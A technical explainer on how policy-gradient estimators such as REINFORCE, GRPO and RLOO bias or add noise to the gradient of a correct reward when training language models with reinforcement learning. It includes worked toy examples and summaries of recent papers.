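# How gradient estimators distort a correct reward in reinforcement learning for language models

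## What a policy gradient is and how an estimate of it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for its own attempts, whereas supervised training uses worked examples. A language model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes an answer. A checking program or a second model then gives the answer a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts. The method became widely known with ChatGPT, whose developers were generally understood to use a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from a partial answer. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To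 Critic* that most open-source projects abandoned the critic after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt.

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the average reward fastest. Nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, because it is an average over every answer the model could write, so training uses an estimate from a handful of sampled answers. The estimate can be wrong by chance, and more samples reduce that error. It can also be wrong on average, in which case training may move the model away from answers that a correct reward scores highly, no matter how many samples it uses. A fault in the reward itself, such as a checker that accepts wrong answers, is a different problem, because then even the exact gradient would train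 the model toward the wrong behavior.

### From a reward to an estimator

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and $R(x,y)$ is the reward. The objective, the quantity that training is meant to raise, is the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

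Some runs subtract a penalty for moving far from a fixed reference model. The policy gradient is the derivative of the objective with respect to $\theta$. For a single prompt, which the notation can then leave out, it takes one line:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

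The reward of a given answer does not depend on $\theta$, so the derivative applies only to the probabilities. The middle step multiplies and divides by $\pi_\theta(y)$, and the last step uses the identity $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) / \pi_\theta(y)$. The first sum runs over too many answers to list, but the last expression is an average over answers that the policy produces, so we can estimate it by sampling.

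The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the score of the answer: the direction in parameter space that makes this answer more likely. Sample $B$ answers, multiply each score by its reward, take the mean, and the result is the REINFORCE estimator:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} R(y_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

Ronald Williams published REINFORCE in 1992. The name abbreviates the three factors in its update, which Lambert interprets in modern terms as the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the score.

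A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. One can therefore treat the whole answer as one action or each token as a separate action. Jang (2026) compares the resulting estimators in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*. If the only reward comes at the end, they are identical because both multiply every token's score by the same number. If rewards arrive along the way, the per-token estimator can have lower variance because it can leave out rewards that came before a token, which that token could not have influenced.

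Practical estimators rarely use the raw reward. They subtract a baseline $b$ from it, and the difference $R(y) - b$ estimates the advantage, meaning how much better this answer is than the policy's average. The subtraction leaves the estimator's average alone so long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

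The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so pushing them all up equally has no effect. The appendix of *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) makes the same argument token by token. This allows slightly more freedom in choosing the baseline, which can depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens, but not on the token itself.

### A policy with one parameter

We can work all of this out by hand for a very small policy. There is one prompt, and the answer is either right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the right answer through the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The objective is $p$, and the true policy gradient is its derivative, $p(1-p)$. The score is $1-p$ for the right answer and $-p$ for the wrong one.

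When $p = 0.1$, the true gradient is 0.09. The single-sample estimate without a baseline equals 0.9 one time in ten, when the policy answers correctly, and 0 otherwise. Its mean equals the true gradient, but its standard deviation is 0.27, three times the mean. Averaging $n$ samples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$, so it takes about nine samples to reduce it to the size of the mean. Even then the estimate is crude, since a batch of nine contains no correct answer 39% of the time ($0.9^9$) and gives an estimate of zero.

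For a success rate of $p$, noise equals signal at $(1-p)/p$ samples. This is 1 sample when $p$ is 1/2 and 99 samples when $p$ is 1/100.

In the same example, subtracting a fixed baseline $b$ from the reward makes the estimate $(1-b)(1-p)$ for a right answer and $bp$ for a wrong one. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is $p(1-p)\left[(1-b)+b\right]$, which equals $p(1-p)$ for every $b$. A wrong answer now contributes to the update too. The estimator lowers its probability, which raises the probability of the right answer because the policy has only two answers.

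### Bias and variance

Bias is the gap between an estimator's average and the true policy gradient. Variance is the scatter of the estimator around its own average. If $g$ is the true gradient and $\hat g_B$ the estimate from $B$ samples, the mean squared error splits cleanly into the two:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B - g\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g_B] - g\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{V/B}_{\text{variance}}$$

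Here $V$ is the variance per sample. Only the second term shrinks as $B$ grows, so doubling the batch size because training looks erratic reduces variance but not bias. If the problem is bias, the larger batch will make the updates follow the wrong direction more consistently.

REINFORCE is unbiased on samples from the current policy, so its error comes entirely from variance. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this variance as the reason that PPO and related methods train an additional network. Jang gives quadratic growth with the length of the answer as a worst case, because the contributions of different tokens may be correlated. For the usual case of a final reward between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues prove that the variance grows at most linearly if the expected squared length of each token's score stays below some constant. The scores of different tokens have zero correlation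 on average, so the expected squared length of their sum is the sum of their expected squared lengths, and multiplying by a reward no larger than 1 cannot increase it. Even with linear growth, the variance can be large for an answer of many thousand tokens.

Mean squared error is a flawed measure of a gradient estimate because rescaling the estimate changes the error without changing the direction. For the one-parameter policy at $p = 0.1$, halving the single-sample estimate raises its squared bias from 0 to about 0.002 and lowers its variance from 0.073 to 0.018, so the error falls by more than two thirds. But halving every estimate is equivalent to halving the learning rate, so the policy still moves in the same direction. With 100 samples, the same halving triples the error.

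For this reason, Wei and colleagues judge estimators by direction. They measure bias by gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimator's average and the true gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way. They measure scatter by the noise scale, the variance per sample divided by the squared length of that average. The noise scale of REINFORCE without a baseline in the one-parameter policy is the $(1-p)/p$ computed above.

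### What bias does depends on its form

**A constant scale factor.** An estimator's average can be $c\,g$, the true gradient $g$ multiplied by a fixed positive $c$. This most often happens when the baseline is the mean reward of a group (the set of answers sampled for one prompt). That mean includes the answer under evaluation, so it breaks the condition that the baseline must not depend on the sampled answer, but the damage is slight. In the one-parameter policy, a group of $G$ answers with $k$ right ones yields an estimate of exactly $\frac{k}{G}\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)$, whose average is $(1-1/G)\,p(1-p)$. With four answers and $p = 0.1$, the average is 0.0675, while the true gradient is 0.09. Wei and colleagues show that the same factor, $1-1/G$, holds for any policy, so the average is too short but points exactly along the true gradient.

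The usual optimizers largely cancel such a factor. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradient estimates into parameter changes. AdamW, the standard one for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and each step is the first average divided by the square root of the second. *Adam* (2014), the original paper on the method, points out that multiplying all gradients by $c$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $c$, so the step stays the same.

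An audit cannot always rely on this cancellation. It assumes that $\epsilon$, a small constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero, is negligible, and *Unit Scaling* (2023) adds the condition that the factor stay constant over all timesteps. With the common decay setting of 0.999, the average of squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand updates, and the mathematics runs of Wei and colleagues lasted 800, so a factor that changes halfway through such a run does not cancel. Nor does it cancel if the run caps the length of the gradient before the optimizer uses it (Wei and colleagues cap it at 1), because scaling then changes which gradients are capped. If the factor multiplies the reward part of the gradient by $1-1/G$ but does not apply to a penalty term, the penalty's effective weight is multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, an increase of a third for groups of four and under 2%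 for groups of 64.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) only multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so it doesn't cancel any scale factor. This matters in practice because *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) argues that SGD is surprisingly strong in reinforcement learning for language models. Anyone who switches from AdamW to SGD can expect every constant factor in the loss to scale the effective learning rate again.

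AdamW does not remove noise either. Its average of squared gradients includes the noise as well as the signal, so noisier gradient estimates lead to shorter steps in the useful direction. At $p = 0.1$, single-sample updates would move the parameter on average about 0.32 of the nominal step, and nine-sample updates about 0.71.

Some estimators **reweight prompts or answers** by multiplying different parts of the gradient by different positive weights. With one prompt and two answers, this hardly matters because the update keeps its sign. With many prompts, it changes what the policy learns first and may change where training ends. Suppose two prompts share one parameter, and their gradients for it are $+0.09$ and $-0.25$. The sum is $-0.16$, so the true update lowers the parameter. An estimator that counts the first prompt three times gets $0.27 - 0.25 = 0.02$ and raises it.

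How serious this is depends on whether the prompts compete. If the model can reach a policy that answers every prompt perfectly, that policy is optimal under any positive weights on the prompts, and the weights affect only how training gets there and how fast. Real models have limited capacity and runs end long before perfection, so in practice the weights determine which prompts improve at the expense of others. Weighting answers is riskier than weighting prompts, because a weight that varies with some property of the answer, such as its length, acts like a change to the reward.

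**A changed optimum.** The worst case is an estimator whose average is zero at the wrong policy, or is not zero at the right one. More samples and longer training then make the result worse. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) produced this failure with a single prompt type and a correct reward. The policies had to state the probability of a random event, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Accurate probabilities maximize this reward on average. GRPO drove the policies to the most extreme values available, while PPO and REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO, where the baseline is the mean reward of the other answers in the group) produced accurate probabilities.

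For example, suppose the event happens 70% of the time. Updates from the times it happens push the stated probability up, and updates from the times it doesn't push it down. With equal weights, the two balance at 0.7. If the estimator gives the upward updates twice the weight, they balance at $1.4/(1.4+0.3)$, about 0.82. In GRPO the ratio of the weights depends on the policy and grows as the policy becomes more confident, so the balance point keeps moving away from one half. The accuracy figures did not reveal this overconfidence. On synthetic data, all the methods scored 75% when the stated probabilities only had to fall on the correct side of one half.

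### The GRPO loss and its five departures

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, and most current variants are edits to its formula. For each prompt $x$ the policy before the update, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$ with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. Training then maximizes

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right]$$

$$J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,\hat D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

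$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

where $J_i$ is the contribution of answer $i$, $|y_i|$ is its number of tokens, $t$ runs over those tokens, $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the function clip confines the ratio to the given range, and $\hat D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the policy and the reference model. Training software minimizes, so the loss is this expression with a minus sign.

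| Part | In the formula | What it changes relative to REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | $-\,\bar R$ | A baseline that includes the answer itself; scales the gradient by $1-1/G$ |
| Division by standard deviation | $1/\sigma_R$ | Reweights prompts, and can move the optimum when outcomes are random |
| Division by length | $1/\lvert y_i\rvert$ | Reweights answers, with less weight per token in long ones |
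| Clipped ratio | $\min(\cdot)$, clip, $\rho_{i,t}$ | Corrects for samples from an older policy, and drops some tokens from the gradient |
| KL term | $-\beta\,\hat D_{i,t}$ | Adds a second aim, staying near the reference model |

At the first update on a fresh batch, the current policy and the old one are the same, so every ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ equals 1, clipping has no effect, and the derivative of the ratio is the token's score. The update is then REINFORCE with the advantage $\hat A_i$ in place of the reward, an extra factor of $1/|y_i|$, and the KL term. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of samples, with groups of 64 and $\beta = 0.04$, so clipping had no effect in that run. Removing the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives the variant that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* named Dr. GRPO.

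The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the reward part of the loss is also zero at that first update, whether the policy is improving or collapsing. This can mislead people who read training logs, because the useful information is in the gradient of the loss, not its value.

Published lists of GRPO's faults do not always separate bias from variance, or one bias from another. Bereket and Leskovec classify RLOO and the version of PPO they use as unbiased, GRPO as biased, and GRPO without the standard deviation as "proportional", meaning correct up to a constant factor. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) instead groups group centering, group normalization and length averaging together as sources of systematic distortion, although subtracting the group mean only rescales the gradient. It also counts the large gradients of low-probability tokens as a distortion,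 but they are not a bias by the definitions above. In the one-parameter policy at $p = 0.1$, the rare right answer has a score of 0.9 and the common wrong one a score of $-0.1$, and the large score exactly compensates for the rarity. Large scores on rare tokens do add variance. A method that gives those tokens less weight may train more smoothly, but the exact policy gradient does not contain that reweighting.

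## Checking first that the exact gradient carries a signal

Some training runs fail even though the estimator works as intended. If the true policy gradient is close to zero on most prompts, a perfect estimate will be too, and a better baseline or normalization will not help much.

When the one-parameter policy has $p = 0.001$, the true gradient $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001, although the expected reward could still rise by 0.999. A group of 16 answers contains a success only 1.6% of the time, so nearly every group gives an estimate of zero, which can look like a fault in the estimator. Larger groups would give fewer zero estimates but would not increase the true gradient. A group of 693 answers would contain a success about half the time, but the average estimate would still be about 0.001.

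How much this slows training depends on the starting value of $p$. With small steps along the exact gradient, $p$ follows $dp/dt = p^2(1-p)^2$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Reaching $p = 1/2$ takes $t \approx 13$ from a start of 0.1 and $t \approx 1{,}013$ from a start of 0.001. Supervised training on the right answer raises $\log p$ instead of $p$. Its gradient is $1-p$, which is largest when $p$ is near 0, so going from 0.001 to 1/2 takes only $t \approx 7.9$.

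### Prompts whose answers all earn about the same reward

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. Let $V(x)$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$, with rewards between $-1$ and 1, and let $\sigma(x)$ be the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

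where $L$ is the answer's length in tokens. The factor $\gamma$ is the most that the model's logits (the raw outputs that the softmax function turns into token probabilities) can move per unit change in the parameters. The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side. A prompt whose answers all earn the same poor reward therefore has no gradient, just like one whose answers are all perfect.

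The proof splits answers by whether their reward lies more than a cutoff $c$ from the prompt's average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the answers beyond the cutoff have a total probability of at most $\sigma^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4L\gamma\sigma^2/c^2$ to the size of the gradient. The other answers contribute at most $2L\gamma c$, because their rewards are nearly equal and probabilities sum to 1, so their effects on the gradient nearly cancel. With $c = \sigma^{2/3}$, the two parts add up to the bound, $6L\gamma\sigma^{2/3}$.

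A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. Subtracting $V(x)$ as a baseline leaves the gradient unchanged, so the gradient is the average of $(R - V)$ times the score, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le \sigma(x)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}$$

In the one-parameter policy both factors equal $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and their product is exactly the true gradient.

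Razin and colleagues point out that AdamW rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with almost no gradient still contributes almost nothing next to the others. If the batch held only that prompt, AdamW would cancel the small factor, as it does any constant factor in the whole gradient. Razin and colleagues also extend the result to PPO.

The experiments used PPO on seven text-generation datasets with two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had rewards with a low mean and a standard deviation near zero. On two of these, NarrativeQA and ToTTo, the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward correlated with how much reinforcement learning changed that reward (0.48 and 0.46). For supervised fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16. On IMDB, where most prompts with a low standard deviation already had a high reward, the correlation was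 0.72 for both methods.

These correlations could also arise because PPO never sampled the good answers. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few labels, where a program can compute the exact gradient from every label's reward. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label. Reinforcement learning did well when that label was among those the model had learned. Otherwise it failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time, even with exact gradients, while supervised training got there quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs time of order at least $1/\sigma^2$ and supervised training at most $\ln(1/\sigma)$, the same pattern as 1,013 against 7.9 above.

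A short supervised phase improved the reward, but higher learning rates, a temperature on the logits and a bonus for more random outputs did not. On NarrativeQA, supervised training on 1% of the prompts, with 40% of the usual steps, let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. The inequality holds for any softmax model, but these models are tiny by current standards, so the share of affected prompts would need to be measured again in a modern run.

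### Stalling at a mediocre answer

A prompt can also start with plenty of reward variation and lose it during training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed which answers gain probability when a policy follows the exact gradient. Their setting has one prompt, a finite list of answers, and a policy that computes each answer's logit as a linear function of fixed features. If the features of different answers are orthogonal and have length 1, the logit of answer $y$ grows at the rate

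$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(R(y) - V\big)$$

which is the answer's own probability times its advantage. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore outgrow a rare answer that is much better.

Suppose the best answer gets a reward of 1 and has probability 1%, a mediocre answer gets 0.8 and has probability 90%, and a poor answer gets $-1$ and has the remaining 9%. The average reward is 0.64. The best answer has an advantage of 0.36 and the mediocre one 0.16, but the mediocre answer's logit grows 40 times as fast (0.144 against 0.0036). Since probabilities sum to 1, the best answer's probability falls at first, even though the reward is correct and the gradient is exact. If the mediocre answer got $-1$ instead, the best answer's probability would rise from the start.

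Shang and colleagues prove that this detour can be very long. If the best answer has initial probability $p_\star$, training on the true reward takes time at least of order $p_\star^{-14/13}$ to get near the best reward. If the mediocre answer instead gets the lowest reward, training takes time at most of order $p_\star^{-1}$. The ratio of these bounds grows without limit as $p_\star$ shrinks, but slowly, rising only tenfold when the best answer becomes ten trillion times rarer. The real gap may be wider, because the first bound is only a minimum.

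The theorem also assumes an extreme starting point. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and $-1$, its conditions require the best answer to start with a probability below about one in a million and the poor answers to start with a combined 4% to 8%, which leaves about 92% or more for the mediocre answer. The same paper's simulations with these rewards support the mechanism. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled, and the stall lasted longer when the best answer's starting probability was lower. Lowering the mediocre answer's reward to $-1$ removed the stall.

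Measuring reward variation before training would not predict this. In the example above, the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.52 and the altered one 0.20, yet the altered reward trains better. Shang and colleagues note the same reversal in their theorem, where the variation collapses later, as the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer.

So a wrong reward can speed up learning of the right behavior. Other errors hardly matter, such as misjudging an answer that still scores below the policy's initial average, because such answers generally don't gain probability. Errors on very improbable answers are also harmless, although the proof's tolerance for them shrinks exponentially with training time. The benefit of marking down mediocre answers depends on the answers having orthogonal features. If the mediocre and best answers are similar enough, learning one helps the policy learn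 the other, and marking down the mediocre answer can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure for reward models to ignore ranking errors among answers scoring below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain from training better than the usual one, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

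A second experiment, closer to everyday reward design, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each carried two extra instructions. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. If the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, the partial reward could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. If the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, the partial reward taught both instructions quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the exact gradient because GRPO adds its own distortions.

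### Routine turns in long tasks

In tasks with many turns, the exact gradient can carry a signal even when its estimate is mostly noise. For example, a coding agent might take 200 actions, of which only four affect whether it fixes the bug. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) call a turn routine if the final reward has the same distribution whichever action the policy takes there, and critical otherwise. They define the decision density $\rho$ as the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns.

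They measure an estimator $\hat g$ by its signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR}(\hat g) = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|}{\sqrt{\sum_k \text{Var}[\hat g_k]}}$$

where $k$ runs over the parameters. For a single sample this is 1 divided by the square root of the noise scale.

GRPO multiplies the score of every turn by the same advantage. On a routine turn, the action and the reward are unrelated, so this product averages to zero, but it is usually nonzero in any one attempt. Routine turns therefore add variance but no signal. A perfect critic removes this variance by giving them an advantage of exactly zero. If the number of critical turns is fixed, GRPO's variance grows in proportion to the total number of turns, so the ratio of the critic's SNR to GRPO's grows as $\rho^{-1/2}$, where $\rho$ is the decision density. If the critic makes random errors that add variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ per turn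 to the gradient, the ratio grows only as $1/\sqrt{\rho + \sigma_\epsilon^2}$. Once $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is much larger than $\rho$, more routine turns barely increase the ratio.

Pernot and Retault tested this by training a 30,000-parameter transformer in a toy environment with four critical choices among doors, each followed by up to 50 routine turns. The fitted exponent was $-0.508$, close to the predicted $-1/2$. The perfect critic's SNR was 2.3 times that of the GRPO-style estimator with no routine turns, and 17.4 times with 50 after each choice.

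The gain in training speed was much smaller. With 50 routine turns per choice, the GRPO-style estimator needed about 225 updates to reach a reward of 0.9, compared with 102 with a critic. With no routine turns, both needed fewer than 80. Counting updates also makes the critic look more efficient than it was, because the critic in these runs averaged eight fresh attempts from every state visited. At 204 turns, each original attempt required more than 1,600 extra ones. The paper did not measure decision density in real language-model agents, so the size of the effect in them is unknown.

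### Counting mixed groups before training

The cheapest check is to sample a group of answers for each of a few hundred prompts, using the prompt format, temperature and group size planned for training, and count the groups that contain both high and low rewards. *LEEPS* (2026) calls this share the non-trivial ratio. Only these mixed groups contribute to the reward part of a GRPO update. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$, a group of $G$ answers is mixed with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$:

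| Success rate | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

The average success rate doesn't determine how many groups contain both successes and failures. If a model always solves 18% of the prompts and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 18%, but no group is mixed. For a given average, any variation in success rate between prompts lowers the share of mixed groups.

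Counting all-right and all-wrong groups separately helps, because only the all-wrong groups have reward left to gain. More samples can help separate prompts the model can't solve from those it rarely solves, though even 512 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 0.6%. Groups with identical rewards can still update the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained on 190 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

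Changing the prompt can be enough to fix a failing run. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With instructions alone, the model often produced the requested answer tags but solved only 0.08% of the problems, so all eight answers in a group were wrong with probability 0.994. A prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, which no change to the estimator could have done, and 80% of groups then carried a signal.

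Another option is to drop the prompts that don't produce mixed groups. *LEEPS* tries to select informative prompts before sampling, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, resamples until it has enough mixed groups. Dropping prompts saves computation, but it doesn't help with the dropped prompts, and using only mixed groups introduces its own bias.

**Changing the starting model** works by making good answers less rare, as the short supervised phase did for Razin and colleagues. The share of unmixed groups also changes during training, so it is worth logging throughout the run. *EP-GRPO* (2026) notes that these groups are common early on, when hard tasks produce only failures, and again late, when the model solves everything.

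**Changing the reward's shape** has the least predictable effect. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the share of prompts with varying rewards separately for each reward function, because partial credit can turn an all-wrong group into a mixed one. Suppose a model follows an easy instruction half the time and both instructions one time in a thousand. With groups of 16, an all-or-nothing reward makes 1.6% of groups mixed, while giving half credit for the easy instruction makes more than 99.9% mixed. But nearly all of the new signal comes from the easy instruction, which can leave the policy stalled at a mediocre answer. The share of groups with at least one fully correct answer is still 1.6%, so with partial credit this share is worth tracking alongside the mixed share.

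## Choosing a baseline from the group's own rewards

*Back to Basics* (2024) brought RLOO, the leave-one-out estimator that Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019, to language models. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$, the baseline is

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

### Leave-one-out and the full group mean

The answers in a group are independent samples, so the reward of one answer has no connection to the score of another. For $j \neq i$,

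$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_j\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)\right] = \mathbb{E}[R_j]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)\right] = 0$$

The baseline $b_i$ is an average of such rewards, so subtracting it leaves the estimator's average unchanged for any group of two or more.

GRPO subtracts the full group mean $\bar R$, which includes the answer's own reward. Since $\bar R = \left(R_i + (G-1)\,b_i\right)/G$,

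$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

In a group of four with one right answer, leave-one-out gives the right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer $-1/3$, while the full mean gives 0.75 and $-0.25$. The full mean shrinks every advantage by the same factor, so the gradient keeps its direction in each sampled group, not only on average. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) concludes that Dr. GRPO and RLOO are practically equivalent. Code that already subtracts the group mean becomes RLOO if it divides the sum of the gradient terms by $G-1$ instead of $G$, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out.

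The factor becomes a problem if group sizes differ within a run. Using the full mean as the baseline scales the gradient to 75% for a group of 4 and 98% for a group of 64, so prompts with the larger group get about 31% more weight. A leave-one-out baseline avoids this uneven weighting.

Both baselines can fail if an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, for example through a bonus for being different from them. The other rewards then change with the answer, so subtracting them changes the gradient. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO in effect rewards an answer for lowering the rewards of its groupmates. The remedy is to recompute the other rewards as if the answer were not in the group and use their mean as the baseline. This baseline gives an unbiased estimate if the goal is to credit each answer with the others held fixed.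 If the goal is to raise the whole group's reward, the advantage must also include the answer's effect on the other rewards.

### When the mean reward adds variance

Some unbiased baselines give much noisier estimates than others. In the one-parameter policy, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;|b-(1-p)|$:

| Success rate $p$ | No baseline | Mean reward, $b = p$ | Best baseline, $b = 1-p$ |
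|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0 |

At $p = 0.9$, subtracting the mean reward gives the estimate eight times the standard deviation it has with no baseline. Without a baseline, a right answer contributes 0.1 and a wrong one 0, both close to the true gradient of 0.09. With the mean reward of 0.9 as the baseline, a right answer contributes only 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. With a baseline of 0.1, both contribute 0.09. Subtracting the mean reward reduces variance for this policy only when $p$ is below 2/3.

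To find the best baseline for any policy, write $s$ for the answer's score. The variance is $\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)^2\|s\|^2\right]$ minus the squared length of the true gradient, which doesn't depend on $b$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\|s\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|s\|^2\right]} = \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\text{Cov}\left(R,\,\|s\|^2\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|s\|^2\right]}$$

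This is a mean reward in which answers with large scores count for more. It equals the ordinary mean only if reward and squared score length are uncorrelated. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, assume they are uncorrelated to prove that, for large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt beats the group mean. They support this assumption indirectly, by citing the success of methods such as PPO that use the expected reward as a baseline. For the one-parameter policy, the assumption holds only at $p = 1/2$.

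Even so, the eightfold increase above is probably not typical of language models. Zhou and colleagues measured gradient errors on 500 arithmetic questions with the Qwen2.5-0.5B base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model with worked examples in the prompt. Using no baseline gave the largest error in all three cases. They did not test $b^\star$, so the results don't show how much better than the mean it would have been.

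Language-model training rarely uses $b^\star$ because computing it requires the length of each answer's score vector. Ordinary training computes only the summed gradient of a whole batch, so getting the individual lengths would take a separate backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) for each answer. A method called OPO avoids these extra passes by using the number of tokens in each answer as a proxy for the length of its score vector.

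Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, use a different baseline at each token position. They weight each answer's reward by the sum of its squared token scores up to that position. To avoid the extra backward passes, they replace each squared score with the squared gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the logits, which the model's output probabilities already determine:

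$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\,\pi_\theta(y_t) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, sampling the likely one gives a weight of 0.02 and sampling the unlikely one gives 1.62. Confident tokens therefore hardly affect the baseline.

Li and colleagues report that groups of 4 with this baseline matched the performance of groups of 32 and cut token use by more than 65%. In their runs with Qwen3-8B-Base, the competing methods collapsed after their gradient length surged, while theirs stayed stable.

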